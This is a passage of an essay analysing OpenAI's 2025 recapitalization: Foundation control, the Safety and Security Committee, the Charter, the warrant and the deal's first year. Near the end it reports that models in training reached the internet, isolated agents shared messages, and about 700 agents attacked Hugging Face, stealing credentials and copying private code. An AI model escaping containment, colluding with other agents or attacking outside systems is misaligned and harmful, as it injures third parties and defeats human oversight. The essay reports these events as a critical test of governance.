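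Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who signed the letter, thought only Musk's lawsuit or action by the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's mission. Attorneys general can choose which cases to pursue and what terms to accept, and if they settle for too little, the public has little recourse beyond the next election. In April 2025 California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, which left him free to deal with OpenAI separately.

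Twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The timing suggests the letter may have influenced the decision, but the company was under other pressure too. Both attorneys general were reportedly already looking into the restructuring, and a coalition that had grown to about 50 California organizations had been pressing Bonta to investigate since January. The coalition had focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price, whereas Adler and his co-signatories told the attorneys general that it should not sell.

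## The October 2025 recapitalization measured against Adler's concerns

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the planned PBC, but confirmed that it would remove the caps on investors' profits.

### Why critics still doubted the May 2025 plan

A week later, Not for Private Gain (2025) sent the attorneys general a second, shorter letter, which Adler did not sign. Its five signatories thought the new plan might be a step in the right direction but doubted that control meant much if the company's directors no longer had to put the mission first.

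The old company's operating agreement placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit. A PBC's directors owe no such duty unless the company writes it into its certificate of incorporation (its founding document). The nonprofit's power to choose the directors does not solve this problem. If it fired a director for putting profit ahead of safety, the replacement would owe the same duty to balance profit against the mission and, facing the same facts, might have to make the same choice.

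The nonprofit would also have less power. It had managed the old company through an entity it wholly owned, so it could make any decision for it. A controlling shareholder can normally only elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions. Because the attorneys general supervise the charity rather than the company, they would lose whatever power the charity lost. That would leave enforcement to large shareholders, who had not enforced a Delaware PBC's mission in any reported case.

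The signatories asked for the certificate to include a duty to put the mission first. They also asked for either stronger powers for the nonprofit or some other way to enforce that duty.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its first plan. She credited OpenAI's change of course in May 2025 to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her claim is plausible because the two could have blocked the deal, though officials have an interest in claiming such victories.

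Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in the two agreements.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than its 26% stake. Class N stock lets it appoint all of the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that carry votes on directors.

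OpenAI agreed to publish a report on its mission at least once a year and to send senior executives to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. If OpenAI breaks these terms, Bonta can take it to court in San Francisco for the breach itself, which is probably easier to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty.

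Adler is not known to have said whether the recapitalization addressed his concerns. The New York Times published an essay by him on the day the deal closed, and DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprinted it, but it was about whether the public should believe OpenAI's claims about erotica and users' mental health. Common Dreams quoted the essay in an article on the restructuring. In those passages, Adler wrote that OpenAI had given "too little attention to established risks" and had released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT without testing for sycophancy, but he did not discuss who should control the company.

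The comparison below is therefore not his. It applies the concerns he raised in April to terms that OpenAI settled six months later.

| Adler's concern | 2019–2025 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit, down to management decisions | The PBC's own board | The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can halt releases; the PBC's board decides the rest |
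| Whom the directors must serve | The mission first | A balance of mission, shareholders and others | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance on everything else |
| Whether the stop-and-assist commitment binds | It came before profit in the company's operating agreement | OpenAI did not say | OpenAI's agreements with the states cover the Charter; the PBC's certificate does not |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC by default | The PBC, subject to the Foundation's safety powers |
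| Whether money can replace control | The nonprofit had both control and all profits above the caps | Shares and no control | 26% of the shares, a warrant for more, and partial control |

### Control, and the people who hold it

The Foundation's power over appointments is weaker than it looks, because its directors are mostly supervising themselves. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, was also a director of the PBC. OpenAI had to have a second Foundation-only director within a year. Not for Private Gain warned that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if the Foundation's directors turned out to be loyal mainly to the PBC. Todor Markov, the former employee who had attacked Altman's integrity in court, was a little more hopeful, telling Obsolete that the directors' duty to the mission still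 gives the attorneys general a way to intervene.

Shareholders other than the Foundation also have some power over the board. According to Not for Private Gain, which cites the PBC's certificate, shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's 26% counts in such a vote. Obsolete and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* both described the Foundation's power to remove directors as exclusive, but the California memorandum applies "sole" only to appointments.

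If each share carries one vote, every shareholder votes, and the stakes are those of October 2025, the Foundation cannot block a director's removal alone, because blocking takes more than a third of the votes and it holds 26%. The other shareholders hold 74%, enough to remove a director if they all vote together. They need Microsoft, because without it they hold only 47%. Even with Microsoft's 27%, they need another 39.7 points, or about 84% of the shares that employees and other investors hold. The Foundation can therefore protect a director if holders of a little over 7% of the company vote with it.

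OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If all of that money bought new shares and Microsoft bought none, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, Microsoft's fell to 23%, and everyone else's rose to 55%. This doesn't change how the recapitalization measures up against Adler's concerns, though the Foundation now needs more support from other shareholders.

Shareholders who vote to remove a director cannot choose the replacement, because the Foundation does that. Their power is mainly the threat of removal, which matters to directors who want to keep their seats.

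The chief executive also became harder to remove, according to evidence from an expert witness for Musk at the 2026 trial, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Firing him used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board and now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. The Foundation could get around this by replacing directors first, but it would have to be very determined.

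### A duty that covers safety and security

The PBC's certificate of incorporation allows its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Because the rule is in the certificate, it binds the directors directly. It gives Adler much of what he wanted on safety and security, the decisions he knew best.

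The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Kolter, can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as the PBC's directors.

In the earlier example, a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and a four-month delay would cost $2 billion. The committee could impose the delay, and the PBC's directors could not weigh the shareholders' $2 billion against it. If the committee let the release go ahead for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue. This protection is about as strong as the old structure's, and the rule is more explicit. As before, a determined board could argue that the money served the mission.

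The protection is weaker for decisions outside safety and security. Not for Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example, where OpenAI's commercial interests could easily conflict with the public's. If the company lobbied against a testing law like the one Adler proposed, its directors could probably treat that as ordinary business.

The boundary is also unclear, because the committee's detailed powers are in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and helped write the Not for Private Gain statement, thinks the committee can arguably decide for itself what counts as safety and security. He said this in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, recorded a week after the deal. If he is right, the committee's four members formally have enormous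 power, but they are part-time directors, and three of them also sat on the PBC's board.

### The Charter outside the certificate

Sources differ on whether the stop-and-assist commitment still binds OpenAI. The summary of Whitmer's interview calls the Charter "binding", but according to the statement he co-wrote, the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate, and it is not there.

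The disagreement is mostly about who could enforce OpenAI's promises about its Charter. OpenAI made them to two attorneys general, who can hold the company to them. But the PBC's directors take their duties from its certificate of incorporation and Delaware law, so a shareholder trying to enforce the promises would have little to rely on.

The wording of the promises is also open to dispute. In Delaware, Jennings announced that the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. The California memorandum requires the PBC to "publish" the Charter and describes the Charter as containing the principles the company will use. OpenAI could argue that it satisfies the California term by keeping the Charter on its website. Jennings's office would presumably resist such a narrow reading, since one of its lawyers called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

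The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the stop-and-assist commitment, but they did not replace the Charter. In September, Not for Private Gain (2026) found the Charter still online with the commitment in it. OpenAI had said little about how it would carry out the commitment. The Charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival qualifies, so even a willing attorney general would struggle to prove a breach.

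### AGI becomes a product

The Foundation did worst on the governance of AGI, which the old arrangement had reserved for the nonprofit. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models once an independent panel has verified them. The PBC can also sell AGI, and its investors share in the profits without a cap.

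The Foundation can still stop the release of an AGI it thinks is unsafe. It cannot insist that a safe AGI go first to hospitals, governments, or people who could not otherwise afford it, except by appointing directors who might favor that. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". He also found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone after licensing it to a company it does not control.

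*Not for Private Gain* recognized that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with a stock-market listing. That difficulty explains why OpenAI wanted to restructure, but it does not make the restructuring good for the mission.

### What the Foundation's money buys

Adler doubted that any reasonable price could make up for the loss of control. The Foundation gave up part of its control and received shares worth about $130 billion, far more than the reported $30 billion the December plan seemed to offer. OpenAI's value had risen a great deal in the meantime, so the increase was smaller as a share of the company, from between 9% and 19% to 26%.

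Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a fair price, because OpenAI has not disclosed the final profit caps or the full terms of the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It is some reassurance that Jennings hired her own financial adviser. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Obsolete reported his view that control alone was worth 20–40% of the company. On that estimate, the 26% stake could roughly compensate the Foundation for losing control, but would leave little or nothing for the profits above the caps. However, the Foundation kept some control, so this comparison makes the deal look somewhat worse than it was.

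A larger stake would address Zvi's complaint but not Adler's, which was about control. The same is true of the initial $25 billion that the Foundation has promised for health research and "AI resilience".

The warrant may even make the Foundation a worse overseer, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. A tenfold rise would make it worth $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. The Information, as quoted by Obsolete, reported that the Foundation could then receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

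*Not for Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would be safer for the public, and that it could bias the committee's decisions on releases. Any single delay would have a small effect. A four-month pause with no growth would raise the required growth rate only from 16.6% to about 17.0% a year. A policy of regular caution would have a larger effect, especially if rivals took OpenAI's customers in the meantime. And because the warrant pays nothing below the threshold, the Foundation would have reason to take bigger risks if it were falling short.

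The old structure also had this problem, because the nonprofit owned the profits above the caps and would have gained even more from extreme success. But it set no deadline, and the directors had full power to put the mission first.

### How others judged the deal

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, claimed in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". He wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general and was better as a result, but he did not mention the best evidence for his claim, which was the committee's power to halt releases and the mission-only rule. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, suspected that OpenAI did not want investors to notice these provisions.

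Not for Private Gain judged the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December plan. Whitmer agreed. He thought there was at least a reasonable argument that it was also better than the old structure as OpenAI had operated it in practice, since the nonprofit's full control had done little visible good and two attorneys general were now paying attention. He still called it "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been.

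Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Adler's argument in April was open to the same doubt. Weissman wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources to new charities.

### The structure's first year

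At Musk's trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best known evidence against Weissman's view, but the public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee. A company also may not mind a short delay that does it little harm.

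A much harder test came that summer. According to Not for Private Gain, models that OpenAI was training found a way onto the internet in May, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began sharing messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

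OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt a release did not help, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee can also require safety measures during development, but only if it knows something is wrong. Adler had raised both problems in April, when he called for testing before companies use models internally and described how little even safety staff knew about upcoming models.

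The committee also seems understaffed. By early September the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to help oversee the PBC. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's legal role, but that is an odd description of a body that can veto the company's releases.

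OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when models are safe to release, was also out of date. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, so it does not mention the two separate boards or the committee's power to halt a release. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, but it had not done so when OpenAI decided that its then-unreleased Astra models might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and said in August that it would revise the policy.

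In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, to both boards. In early September Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board, and the deadline for having a second was less than two months away.

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The PBC cannot take away the Class N powers without the Foundation's consent. But the California memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up its Class N shares, and in September nine of the board's ten members were also directors of the PBC, which those shares control.
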